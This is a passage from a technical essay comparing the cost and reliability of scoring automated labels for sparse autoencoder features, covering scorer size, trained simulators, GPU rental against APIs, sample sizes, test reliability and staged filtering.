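If the figures come from the explainer comparison, the paper has no fuzzing or detection results for an 8B scorer. If they come from the scorer comparison, the six-point drop on fuzzing is due to worse scoring. Or Llama 8B may have both written and scored the labels in a single run, in which case the drop combines worse labels with worse scoring.

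The ranges offer a clue. Suppose a small scorer gives the opposite answer to the large one on a random share $\varepsilon$ of the contexts. Its accuracy is then

$$s_{\text{small}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,(s_{\text{large}} - 0.5)$$

A fall in the median from 0.76 to 0.70 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.12. With that $\varepsilon$, high scores should fall the most, and the middle range should shrink from 0.67–0.86 to 0.63–0.78. The range in the paper is 0.60–0.81, so low scores fell more than high ones. This could be because the 8B model wrote poor labels for difficult features or because an 8B scorer struggled mainly with complicated labels, and the ranges don't distinguish between the two.

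Other evidence supports the direction of the effect, but not its size. The simulation ranges suggest that Paulo and colleagues ran Llama 8B as a simulator and that it scored lower than the 70B model. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI also found that the scorer's size affected detection and fuzzing scores for the same labels.

Larger models can also struggle with scoring. EleutherAI's default scorer, a compressed Llama 3 70B, did very badly at recognising wrongly marked contexts in fuzzing, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model and suggested giving the scorer more worked examples and testing stronger models.

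### Lower scores and changed rankings

Two small scorers can have the same average and be very unequal in value. Here are invented detection scores for five labels:

| Label | Large scorer | Small scorer A | Small scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

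Scorer A is always six points below the large scorer, so adding six points recovers the original scores. Scorer B has the same mean, but its rank correlation with the large scorer is only 0.30. A researcher who wanted to keep labels scoring at least 0.70 could lower the threshold to 0.64. With Scorer A, they would then keep labels 1, 2 and 3, as they would with the large scorer. With Scorer B, they would keep label 4 and discard label 3, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

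The correction can be more complicated than a constant. If the small scorer makes random errors, its scores bunch up around 0.5, and a straight line fitted to a sample of labels can stretch them back out:

$$\hat s_{\text{large}} = a + b\,s_{\text{small}}$$

Stretching the scores also increases their sampling noise. With an error rate of 0.12, the small scorer needs about 1.7 times as many contexts to separate two labels equally well. This would raise the cost of detection on Llama 8B from $870 to about $1,480 per million features, compared with $1,770 for the 70B model, and so remove most of the saving over that model. Llama 8B would still be nearly 100 times cheaper than Astra.

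EleutherAI found that scores correlate across scorer sizes and suggested that one could estimate a calibration curve with more data. This is encouraging, but a correlation high enough for averages can still be too low for picking out individual labels.

There is some evidence that changing the scorer changes the rankings, at least for simulation. Paulo and colleagues compared simulation scores with fuzzing scores on 100 features and found a rank correlation of 0.69 when Llama 70B did the simulating and 0.75 when Sonnet did. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so Sonnet must have ordered some labels differently than Llama did.

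A researcher can check a small scorer cheaply before using it on a full dictionary. Using detection to score 500 labels on 100 contexts each costs about $1 on Llama 70B or $73 on Astra. The small scorer should get the same labels and contexts, so that any differences come from the scorers. If the true correlation between the two scorers' scores is around 0.8, a sample of 500 labels estimates it to within about 0.03. The sample should include features from every dictionary in the study, because a small scorer may lose more accuracy on specialised features, and some dictionaries may have more of these.

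Without calibration, using different scorers for two dictionaries can reverse their ranking. Paulo and colleagues compared two Gemma Scope dictionaries using the 70B scorer, and the larger one scored only three points higher on fuzzing. If the 8B scorer lowers scores by six points, using it on the larger dictionary alone would make that dictionary appear worse than the smaller one.

### Small judges in 2025 and 2026

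The most detailed later comparison is in *FADE*, where Puri and colleagues tested models on a task similar to detection. The model reads a label and a text, then rates the text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. They used labels from Neuronpedia for Gemma Scope features and took GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-4o, in percent:

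| Model | GPT-4o rated 2 | GPT-4o rated 1 | GPT-4o rated 0 | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.9 | 22.1 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3 | 9.9 | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 14.6 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 92.6 | 31.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.3 | 44.8 | 93.4 | 88.6 |

The last column seems to be the share of texts that received a usable rating, since the 1B model's 8.8 percent is below its agreement rate in all three groups. Puri and colleagues concluded that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably not good enough for the best results, although the 3B model is still usable for the clear cases.

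In the clear cases, the 8B model agreed with GPT-4o about seven points less often than the 70B model did. This gap is close to the disputed six-point drop on fuzzing, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-4o's rating is a judgment about the text, and a model that disagrees with it might predict the feature's activations better.

The gap matters more when most contexts are negative. GPT-4o rated 243,233 texts 0 and only 19,716 texts 2. The 8B model disagreed on 18 percent of the zeros, which would be about 43,800 texts, more than twice the number of clear positives. At the 70B model's rate, there would be about 27,500 disagreements. These would affect someone using a label to search ordinary text, but a detection test with equal groups hides much of the problem.

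Some tasks suit a small judge better than others. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to select good pairs of features and labels for training a model that writes labels. This open model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token. For each feature, it read the Neuronpedia label and up to 12 contexts with the active tokens marked. It rated how consistent the contexts were and how specific the label was, and decided which contexts the label matched. A stricter second round removed more pairs.

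Such a filter can reject many good labels as long as it lets few bad ones through. Before building it, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features of one Gemma 3 27B dictionary by hand, and only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. At that rate, a judge that accepted 80 percent of the good feature-label pairs and 10 percent of the bad ones would produce a training set that was nearly half bad. The researchers later inspected 50 of the pairs the filter had kept and found them generally sound. This supports using the small judge to filter training data, but the inspection didn't cover the good labels the judge rejected, and it can't show whether a larger judge would have chosen differently.

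*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two mid-size open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B. Each model wrote labels and scored the other's. Swapping the roles shows whether a finding depends on one pairing, but not which model scores better, because the labels change along with the scorer. To compare the scorers, both models would have to score both sets of labels.

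Other studies each used a single scorer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B with the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues sent all their scoring prompts to Gemini Flash, so their ranking of the choices that affect scores does not cover the choice of scorer. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, and newer models of its size may well be better at scoring.

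### Training a small simulator

Training a small model for the task may also improve it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce trained one to help label every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wanted to write many labels per neuron and keep the best, so they needed a scorer that used very little compute. Prompted simulation was too slow, even when done all at once, because it needed a large model and a long prompt.

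Their simulator is a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model whose neurons it scores. Its input is a heading, the label, a second heading and the text, with no instructions, worked examples or placeholders. In one training example, the label is about deadlines for submissions or applications and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st". At each token of the text, the simulator predicts the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token.

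Ideally, Choi and colleagues would have trained it on accurate labels, but writing those by hand is expensive. They used two stages instead.

In the first stage, they took 2,000 random neurons and 109 whose labels mentioned special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text. Activations in this model can be negative, so they treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. For each side, they collected the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. They paired each excerpt with a random label from the many, good and bad, that the explainer had written for that side, and trained the simulator for 1,500 steps of 64 examples each.

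In the second stage, they took a new set of 2,000 neurons and used the first simulator to find the best label for each side of each neuron. They paired each label with 5 of the 25 excerpts and trained a second simulator for 650 steps, with 32 examples per step. Good labels matter here because a model trained on bad ones can learn to ignore the label and guess from the text. The second simulator then scored the labels for the whole model.

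### The price of 23 million scores

The model has 458,752 neurons, and Choi and colleagues scored 25 labels for each of a neuron's two sides, or 22.9 million labels in total. The run took 2,891 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s and cost $5,174, which is $1.79 per hour and about $226 per million labels. They estimate that scoring only the best label for every neuron would take 116 GPU hours. Multiplying that by 25 gives 2,900 hours, which confirms that the $5,174 covers all 25 labels.

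Each score uses 25 excerpts, so a million excerpts cost about $9:

| Method | Cost per million contexts |
|---|---|
| Trained 8B simulator, rented A100s | $9 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B at Groq | $10 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B at DeepInfra | $20 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B, prices in Paulo and colleagues | $68 |
| Simulation all at once, Llama 3.1 70B, same prices | $360 |

The trained simulator is therefore cheaper per excerpt than fuzzing through a 70B API, even at late-2026 prices. It also predicts an activation for every token. Its excerpts are up to 95 tokens long, including a fixed 30-token opening, compared with 32 for the other rows.

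Most of the saving over prompted simulation comes from using a shorter prompt and a smaller model. For a 32-token context and a label of about 20 tokens, the trained simulator's input is about 60 tokens long, compared with 1,049 for the all-at-once prompt. The 8B model also does roughly a ninth of the 70B model's computation per token. Together, these differences reduce the computation by a factor of about 150, or about 25 if the prompted model reuses its computation for the opening of the prompt.

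Scoring was so cheap that writing the labels cost Choi and colleagues three times as much, $15,951 with GPT-4o mini. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, scoring costs several times as much as writing.

### Costs and risks of a trained scorer

The $5,174 doesn't include training the simulator, which probably took little GPU time. The two stages used about 117,000 short examples, which an A100 could process in roughly two hours. If the explainer wrote 25 labels for each side of the training neurons, those labels would cost about $140, and ranking half of them would take another 13 GPU hours. Building and checking the system is the larger expense.

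Some of that work has to be repeated for each new family of models. The simulator and the subject model must split text into tokens in the same way, according to *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the notes for Transluce's code. The Llama simulator therefore can't score Gemma Scope features, which would need a simulator built on a Gemma model. The Llama simulator was also trained on neurons, and SAE features are zero on far more tokens, so it would probably need new training even to score features from a Llama SAE.

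Collecting the excerpts took about 64 hours on two A100s, or roughly $230 at the same hourly price. Other scoring methods also need recorded activations, so this cost is not specific to the simulator.

Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer could also learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people, and then give high scores to labels that people find less useful. A prompted model has had no chance to learn a particular explainer's quirks.

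They checked for this with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B, using labels for 100 neurons from their system and from a human expert:

| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels | Neurons where the automated label scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

Both simulators gave the automated labels a higher average score, and both differences were statistically significant. Multiplying the trained simulator's scores by 0.62 gives averages of 0.38 and 0.34, so a simple calibration fits the averages. But the simulators must have ranked the two labels differently for at least 10 of the 100 neurons. The check therefore supports the comparison of averages, but the trained simulator can't simply replace the 70B model when choosing between two labels for one neuron.

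The trained simulator's scores may also have been biased towards the automated labels, because they were used to select each label from 25 candidates. The human expert could see the simulator's scores too, but tried only about three labels per neuron. Choi and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing the labels on new excerpts.

Puri and colleagues later tested Transluce's labels with *FADE* and found many with high simulation scores but low purity, meaning the neuron also fires strongly on text unrelated to the label. The top tenth of labels by simulation score were only slightly better on two other measures and worse on purity. Training may not be the main cause of this mismatch, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things and Transluce's test, which used mostly the excerpts with the strongest activations, could miss some of them.

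Chen provides more direct evidence about trained scorers. A small model trained on Neuronpedia's test contexts without any labels reached 83 percent of the score of the same model trained with labels. It must have learned from the contexts which answers were likely. Transluce's simulator had a different task and different data, so the 83 percent figure doesn't apply to it, but it could be using the same shortcut. One way to check is to score each neuron with another neuron's label. If the scores stay well above zero, the simulator is relying on something other than the label. At Transluce's price, scoring 10,000 mismatched labels would cost about $2.

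### When renting GPUs beats an API

Suppose a GPU costs $h$ dollars per hour, scoring one feature takes $t$ seconds of its time, and it is busy for a share $u$ of the hours the researcher pays for. Renting is cheaper than an API that charges $c$ dollars per feature when

$$\frac{h\,t}{3600\,u} < c$$

Transluce's run gives a realistic speed for an 8B model. Each A100 processed about 55 excerpts per second, or roughly 6,900 tokens per second if the input averaged 125 tokens. Fuzzing a feature on 100 contexts takes 5,400 new tokens when the software reuses the openings of the prompts. Processing those tokens takes 0.78 seconds, and the estimate below adds 0.1 seconds for generating the answers. For the 70B model, the estimate multiplies both times by 8.75. It uses two hourly prices, the $1 that Puri and colleagues assumed and the $1.79 that Transluce paid.

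| Fuzzing on rented A100s | GPU hours per million features | Cost at $1 per hour | Cost at $1.79 per hour | API price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, openings reused | 245 | $245 | $440 | $1,000 |
| Llama 8B, no reuse | 820 | $820 | $1,460 | $1,000 |
| Llama 70B, openings reused | 2,150 | $2,150 | $3,840 | $2,030 |

Renting can cut the cost of an 8B scorer by more than half, provided the software reuses the openings. For the 70B model, the API is slightly cheaper than renting at the lower rental price and much cheaper at the higher one. This is because the 70B model needs almost nine times as much computation as the 8B model, but DeepInfra charges only about twice as much for it as Groq charges for the 8B model. Newer GPUs would change the figures, which a researcher can recalculate by putting the new GPU's price and speed into the formula.

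The GPUs also have to stay busy. At $1.79 per hour, renting GPUs for the 8B model is cheaper than Groq's standard price only if they are in use at least 44 percent of the time, or 88 percent against Groq's half-price rate for delayed jobs. In the simulation run that Chen describes, the GPU was busy less than 5 percent of the time, and at that rate an API would be much cheaper.

Setting up the software takes time as well. If it costs $500 in staff time, the researcher recovers it after

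$$N = \frac{500}{c_{\text{API}} - c_{\text{GPU}}}$$

features. With an 8B model on A100s at $1.79 per hour, that is about 890,000 features compared with Groq, or 300,000 compared with GPT-6 Luna. For a single dictionary of 131,072 features, renting saves only about $73 over Groq, so the API is the better choice. For all 30 million features of Gemma Scope, it saves about $17,000. A lab with idle GPUs of its own pays little more than electricity and reaches the break-even point sooner.

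The case for renting is much stronger for simulation, because hosted models usually don't return the log-probabilities that the all-at-once method needs. Token-by-token simulation with Llama 8B on Groq costs $28,600 per million features. A prompted Llama 8B on rented A100s, at $1.79 per hour, could do all-at-once simulation for about $1,250, which would recover the $500 after about 18,000 features. A trained simulator of the same size would cost about $430 for the same contexts, so training would save only another $820 per million features. It would save much more compared with a prompted 70B model, which would cost about $11,000.

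## What is lost with cheaper scores and smaller samples?

Fuzzing costs about a fifth as much as all-at-once simulation, and embedding scoring costs less still, but the cheaper tests don't always rank labels in the same order. Paulo and colleagues ran five tests on the same 800 labels, from four layers of a 131,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of tests:

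| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing both depend on individual tokens, while the other three tests depend on whole contexts. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable substitute for simulation, and embedding for detection. Fuzzing and simulation would rank two randomly chosen labels in the same order roughly 78 percent of the time. Embedding and simulation would do so only 59 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

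Even fuzzing can score a label far too high. The label for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Suppose the feature fires on one token of a 12-token address in a 32-token context. Fuzzing marks that token for the scorer, whereas a simulator has to predict where the feature fires. If the simulator predicts the same activation for the whole address and none elsewhere, its correlation is only 0.23.

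Embedding scoring has a different weakness. It compares overall meaning, so it can underrate labels about particular words. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, which is below chance. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit plus installation, but sentences that share only that word can be about unrelated things. Another label, for words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences did mention motion, but the simulator picked the wrong words in them.

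### Agreement with people

Simulation isn't a perfect standard either, so Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels on a total of 700 contexts. The four-point scale ran from labels unrelated to the text to labels that describe the tokens' activation. Fuzzing scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the average ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32.

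With only 81 labels, the order of the top three is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.44 to 0.72 for simulation, so there is no sign that the more expensive simulation agrees better with people. The much cheaper embedding test agrees with people less than fuzzing does, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.50.

The wording of the scale suggests that people rated only contexts in which the feature fires. A label that is too broad fits all of those contexts, so raters would have had little reason to mark it down. Detection would give it a lower score because it also tests contexts where the feature doesn't fire. Some of the disagreement between detection and the raters may therefore come from overly broad labels that the raters scored too high.

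Labels written by people scored much lower than these correlations might suggest. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from human experts with Delphi's on 27 features, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer. The experts' labels averaged 58.0 percent on detection and 58.9 percent on fuzzing, while Delphi's averaged 85.1 and 78.8. The experts had tried to cover edge cases and weak activations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think the added qualifications made the labels harder for the scorer to apply. The gap nearly disappeared on embedding scores, which were 85.9 percent for the experts' labels and 87.5 for Delphi's. Fuzzing scores can therefore match human judgments of short machine-written labels and still be too low for careful labels written by people.

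### How many contexts does a score need?

If the scorer is right on a share $p$ of all possible contexts, a score from $n$ randomly chosen contexts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a label with the median fuzzing score of 0.76. It also gives the chance that a poor label, with a true accuracy of 0.60, scores at least 0.70. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between labels. The reliability estimate uses the spread of scores in Paulo and colleagues' work, where the middle half of labels scored between 0.67 and 0.86. Costs are for Llama 3.1 70B at DeepInfra's prices.

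| Contexts per feature | Standard error | Chance that a 0.60 label scores 0.70 or more | Reliability | Fuzzing cost per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 34% | 0.34 | $100 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.67 | $410 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 0.91 | $2,030 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.95 | $4,060 |

Five contexts are too few to judge a single label. About a quarter of labels with a true accuracy of 0.76 would get a perfect score by luck, so a list of the top labels would include many ordinary ones. Halving the standard error takes four times as many contexts.

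Adding contexts doesn't make a sample representative if they all come from a feature's strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that these often look clean, while the weaker activations, which make up more than 98 percent of the total, are much noisier. A score from 100 of the strongest contexts would have a small standard error but could be far from the label's accuracy on typical activations. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by taking ten contexts from each tenth of the activation range.

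### The average of a dictionary

A researcher who only wants to compare dictionaries can score a small sample of features, because errors on individual labels largely cancel out. If labels differ from one another with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $m$ features has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}{m}}$$

With the spread above, $\sigma$ is about 0.14. Scoring a thousand features with 100 contexts each gives the average score to within half a percentage point, and costs about $2 for fuzzing and 25 cents for the labels. Fuzzing every label costs about $270 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and $61,000 for the 30 million features of Gemma Scope. Scoring every label is necessary only if someone will use the individual scores, for example to hide bad labels from people searching the dictionary.

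To estimate the average score across features, it is cheaper to score more features on fewer contexts each. Writing a label takes about 2,300 tokens, and fuzzing it takes 196 per context. If the explainer and scorer cost the same per token, the best number is around 10 contexts per feature. Scoring about 1,800 features on 10 contexts each gives as precise an average as scoring 1,000 features on 100 each, at roughly a third of the cost. But the individual feature scores would be almost useless, with standard errors of about 14 points.

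A larger sample reduces only random error. If a scorer scores long labels too low, for instance, its average score will still be too low after a million features.

### Repeating the test

These calculations assume that only the choice of contexts varies. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with one part changed and measured the effect. They used SAEs for two subject models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash scored all the labels.

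The team compared four text corpora, five random draws of contexts, two explainers, and four wordings of each label. They reported the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. It's the same idea as the reliability in the table above. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

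| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of contexts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Van der Ben and colleagues concluded that detection was the most stable test overall and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change. Most of the instability was not visible in the averages. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though individual features' scores changed a great deal. Some of the changes between corpora may be genuine, since a feature can behave differently in code than in an encyclopedia. But a new draw from the same corpus should not matter, and the ten best features by simulation on one draw were no more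 likely than chance to be the ten best on another.

Each draw took 10 contexts at random from a feature's 100 strongest, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. Detection added 10 contexts in which the feature was inactive, making 20 in total, compared with the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used. The reliability predicted in the earlier table for 20 contexts is 0.67, well above the 0.18 and 0.07 that van der Ben and colleagues found. Writing a new label for each draw may explain some of the shortfall. Another cause is that detection scores in the draw experiment differed very little between features, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, so changes of about 0.05 are enough to scramble the ranking.

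Averaging several draws would help. If the errors are independent, the average of $m$ draws has a reliability of

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one draw. With ten draws, fuzzing would rise from 0.35 to 0.84 on Pythia and from 0.16 to 0.66 on Apertus. Detection would rise to 0.68 and 0.43.

The mean simulation scores rose and fell together across the five draws on two different models with different features. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Sampling error can't explain this, but a shared random seed could, if it chose contexts of the same ranks in the same order for every feature. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shared shifts would raise the ICC to roughly 0.12 and 0.04. Those values are still poor, so simulation from ten strong contexts seems unreliable.

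### Is fuzzing unreliable?

The result for fuzzing seems to conflict with how well fuzzing scores agree with people. Except by chance, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. A reliability of 0.35 limits the correlation to 0.59, and 0.16 limits it to 0.40. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 with people and 0.75 with simulation, so their fuzzing scores were probably much more reliable than those of van der Ben and colleagues.

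The two studies differ in how well fuzzing worked, as well as in sample size. Van der Ben and colleagues' mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, while the median in Paulo and colleagues' study was 0.76. When nearly every label scores close to chance, small random differences decide the ranking, which may be why even a paraphrase changed it. Van der Ben and colleagues give a good reason to distrust fuzzing scores from about ten contexts, especially when the average is near 0.5, but they don't show that fuzzing on 200 contexts is unreliable.

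The type of SAE hardly mattered in the paper's results, except for detection on Apertus. It accounted for 15 percent of the variation there and 3 percent or less in every other case. Mean detection scores on Apertus were 0.70 for one type of SAE and 0.62 for the other two, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper describes all such effects on Apertus as small.

### What can a high score miss?

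Repeating a test can't reveal a bias that affects every run. Chen makes this point about van der Ben and colleagues' design, and finds such a bias in the contexts stored on Neuronpedia. Each context is 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of those where the feature activates, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token, without using any label, gives an average simulation score of 0.73.

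Chen then ran simulation on contexts cut at random points, using the scorer Jev. Real labels averaged 0.33 and shuffled labels 0.01, so the score did depend on the label in those contexts. Feature rankings on the random cuts and the stored contexts had a correlation of 0.73, and Chen did not find that the bias had reordered the features.

A label can also accurately describe a feature that reflects nothing the subject model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token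 received a new random vector each time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word. A label that names that word is correct and should score highly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. This measure needs only the recorded activations, so it costs almost nothing extra. Paying for simulation instead of fuzzing might not help, because single-word features are also easy to simulate.

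The gap between trained and random models was wider, however, in the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random one-layer models. A sample of 100 features per SAE could also miss a difference of three or four points. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models. Paulo and colleagues tested the opposite case, a random SAE on a trained model, and its median fuzzing score was only 0.55. Fuzzing can therefore detect an untrained SAE, even if it doesn't reliably detect an untrained subject model.

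Other features match their labels only part of the time. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Among the features they tested from a million-feature Gemma Scope dictionary, 1,347 had automated scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The failures came from the features rather than the texts, because when people reviewed a sample of the texts that hadn't activated the feature, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83 percent for real examples themselves.

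Detection rarely catches this problem, because its non-activating contexts are usually random text. For example, a feature might fire on only half of all harmful requests, but the label "harmful requests" would still score well because random text contains few of them. Tian and colleagues also looked at features that fired reliably but had low automated scores. Most looked interpretable, and the low scores seemed to be noise, so discarding features after one cheap test could remove interpretable ones.

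### A cheap test first, an expensive one second

In staged scoring, a cheap test covers every label and an expensive one covers only some of them. If the tests cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per feature and a share $k$ goes on to the second, the total per feature is

$$C = c_1 + k\,c_2$$

The first test discards fewer good labels when its scores correlate more strongly with the second test's. The table assumes that the first test discards the lower-scoring half of the labels and that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution. The last column gives the share of the best labels that the first test discards, where the best labels are those that would score in the top quarter on the second test. Costs are for 100 contexts, with OpenAI's smaller embedding model and Llama 3.1 70B at DeepInfra's prices.

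| First test | Second test | Second test alone, per million | Both stages, per million | Best labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Detection | $1,770 | $970 | 12% |
| Embedding | Fuzzing | $2,030 | $1,100 | 29% |
| Embedding | Simulation, all at once | $10,500 | $5,330 | 36% |
| Fuzzing | Simulation, all at once | $10,500 | $7,280 | 10% |

Embedding works well as a filter for detection. Using it to filter for simulation halves the cost but discards more than a third of the best labels.

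Both stages can also use the same test. To keep labels with a fuzzing accuracy of at least 0.70, the scorer could judge 20 contexts for every label, then another 180 only for labels that scored between 0.60 and 0.80. About half would need the second round, and the cost would fall from $4,060 to around $2,300 per million features. A label with a true accuracy of 0.60 would have less than a 2 percent chance of scoring above 0.80 in the first round and being kept without the second.

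A filter can discard many of the most interesting features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on a model that predicts protein structures. In their expensive test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the odd one out among five stretches of protein, four of which activated the feature. Their filter kept features that also appeared in SAEs trained from other random starting points.

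Of 141 features, 17 passed the Claude test. The filter kept 17 features, nine of which passed the test, so the model cost per success fell by a factor of 5.2. But it rejected the other eight features that passed, including four of the five that detect functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. The saving doesn't account for the cost of training the extra SAEs.

A simpler filter, which kept features that fire mostly on one type of amino acid, did better. It passed 25 features, including 14 of the 17 successes and four of the five functional ones. Jedryszek and Crook devised it after seeing the results for these 141 features, so it needs testing on new ones. It may also work because the judge favors the same kind of feature. A rule that used only amino acid types did slightly better than Claude at finding the odd one out.

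Using the same judge for both rounds of a filter has a similar weakness, because a misunderstanding in the first round can easily recur in the second. Meng and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both rounds of their filter, which required a label to match at least 75 percent of the contexts in the first round and at least seven of eight in the second.

A person can also do the second stage. *DECODE* (2026) presents a tool that uses a feature's average score to choose which labels a person should examine. The person studies the activating contexts before seeing any label, which makes it easier to notice patterns that the explainers missed. Disagreement between tests can also help identify what is wrong with a label. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the right contexts but misses the tokens that matter.

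### Agents for the difficult features

An agent, a language model that runs its own experiments on a feature, is a much more expensive second stage. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it four times. With GPT-4o mini, it made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per feature, as many as detection on 100 contexts. This cost 0.6 cents per feature, or $6,000 per million features, 34 times as much as writing a label in a single call. With the most expensive models, the projected cost was just under 13 cents per feature.

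Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost far more, between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature on Claude Haiku 4.5, and its labels scored slightly lower than Delphi's, averaging 81.6 percent compared with 83.8. In one run it tried 45 rewordings, trying to gain two points. But it wrote better labels for some features on which Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi labelled one feature as responding to the word "on", and the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

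Giving the agent only the features with bad labels would make sense, then. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of Delphi's first 50 labels to be failures. At that rate, a dictionary of 131,072 features would have about 50,000 failed labels, and running the agent on them would cost at least $19,000, compared with $270 for fuzzing every label once.

Sorting features by type before labelling might reduce that cost. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped features by the share of activation that falls on their most common token, which is available from the recorded activations, so that different kinds of features could get different labelling strategies. The best label from any method averaged 91.6 percent for features where that share was at least half and 76.7 percent where it was below a tenth, though each group had only five features. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring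 label beat both Delphi and the agent, but choosing by score also favours wording that suits the scorer.

Low scores don't reliably identify the labels that need revision by an agent. One feature in Parkhamchuk and Payne's set predicts that the next word will be related to applications. A human expert wrote a label saying this, and it scored 55 percent on detection. Delphi's label described patterns in the input instead and scored 85.5 percent. A filter based on detection would have kept Delphi's incorrect label and sent the expert's correct one back for more work.

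## Which scores do large dictionary releases report, and did cost decide it?

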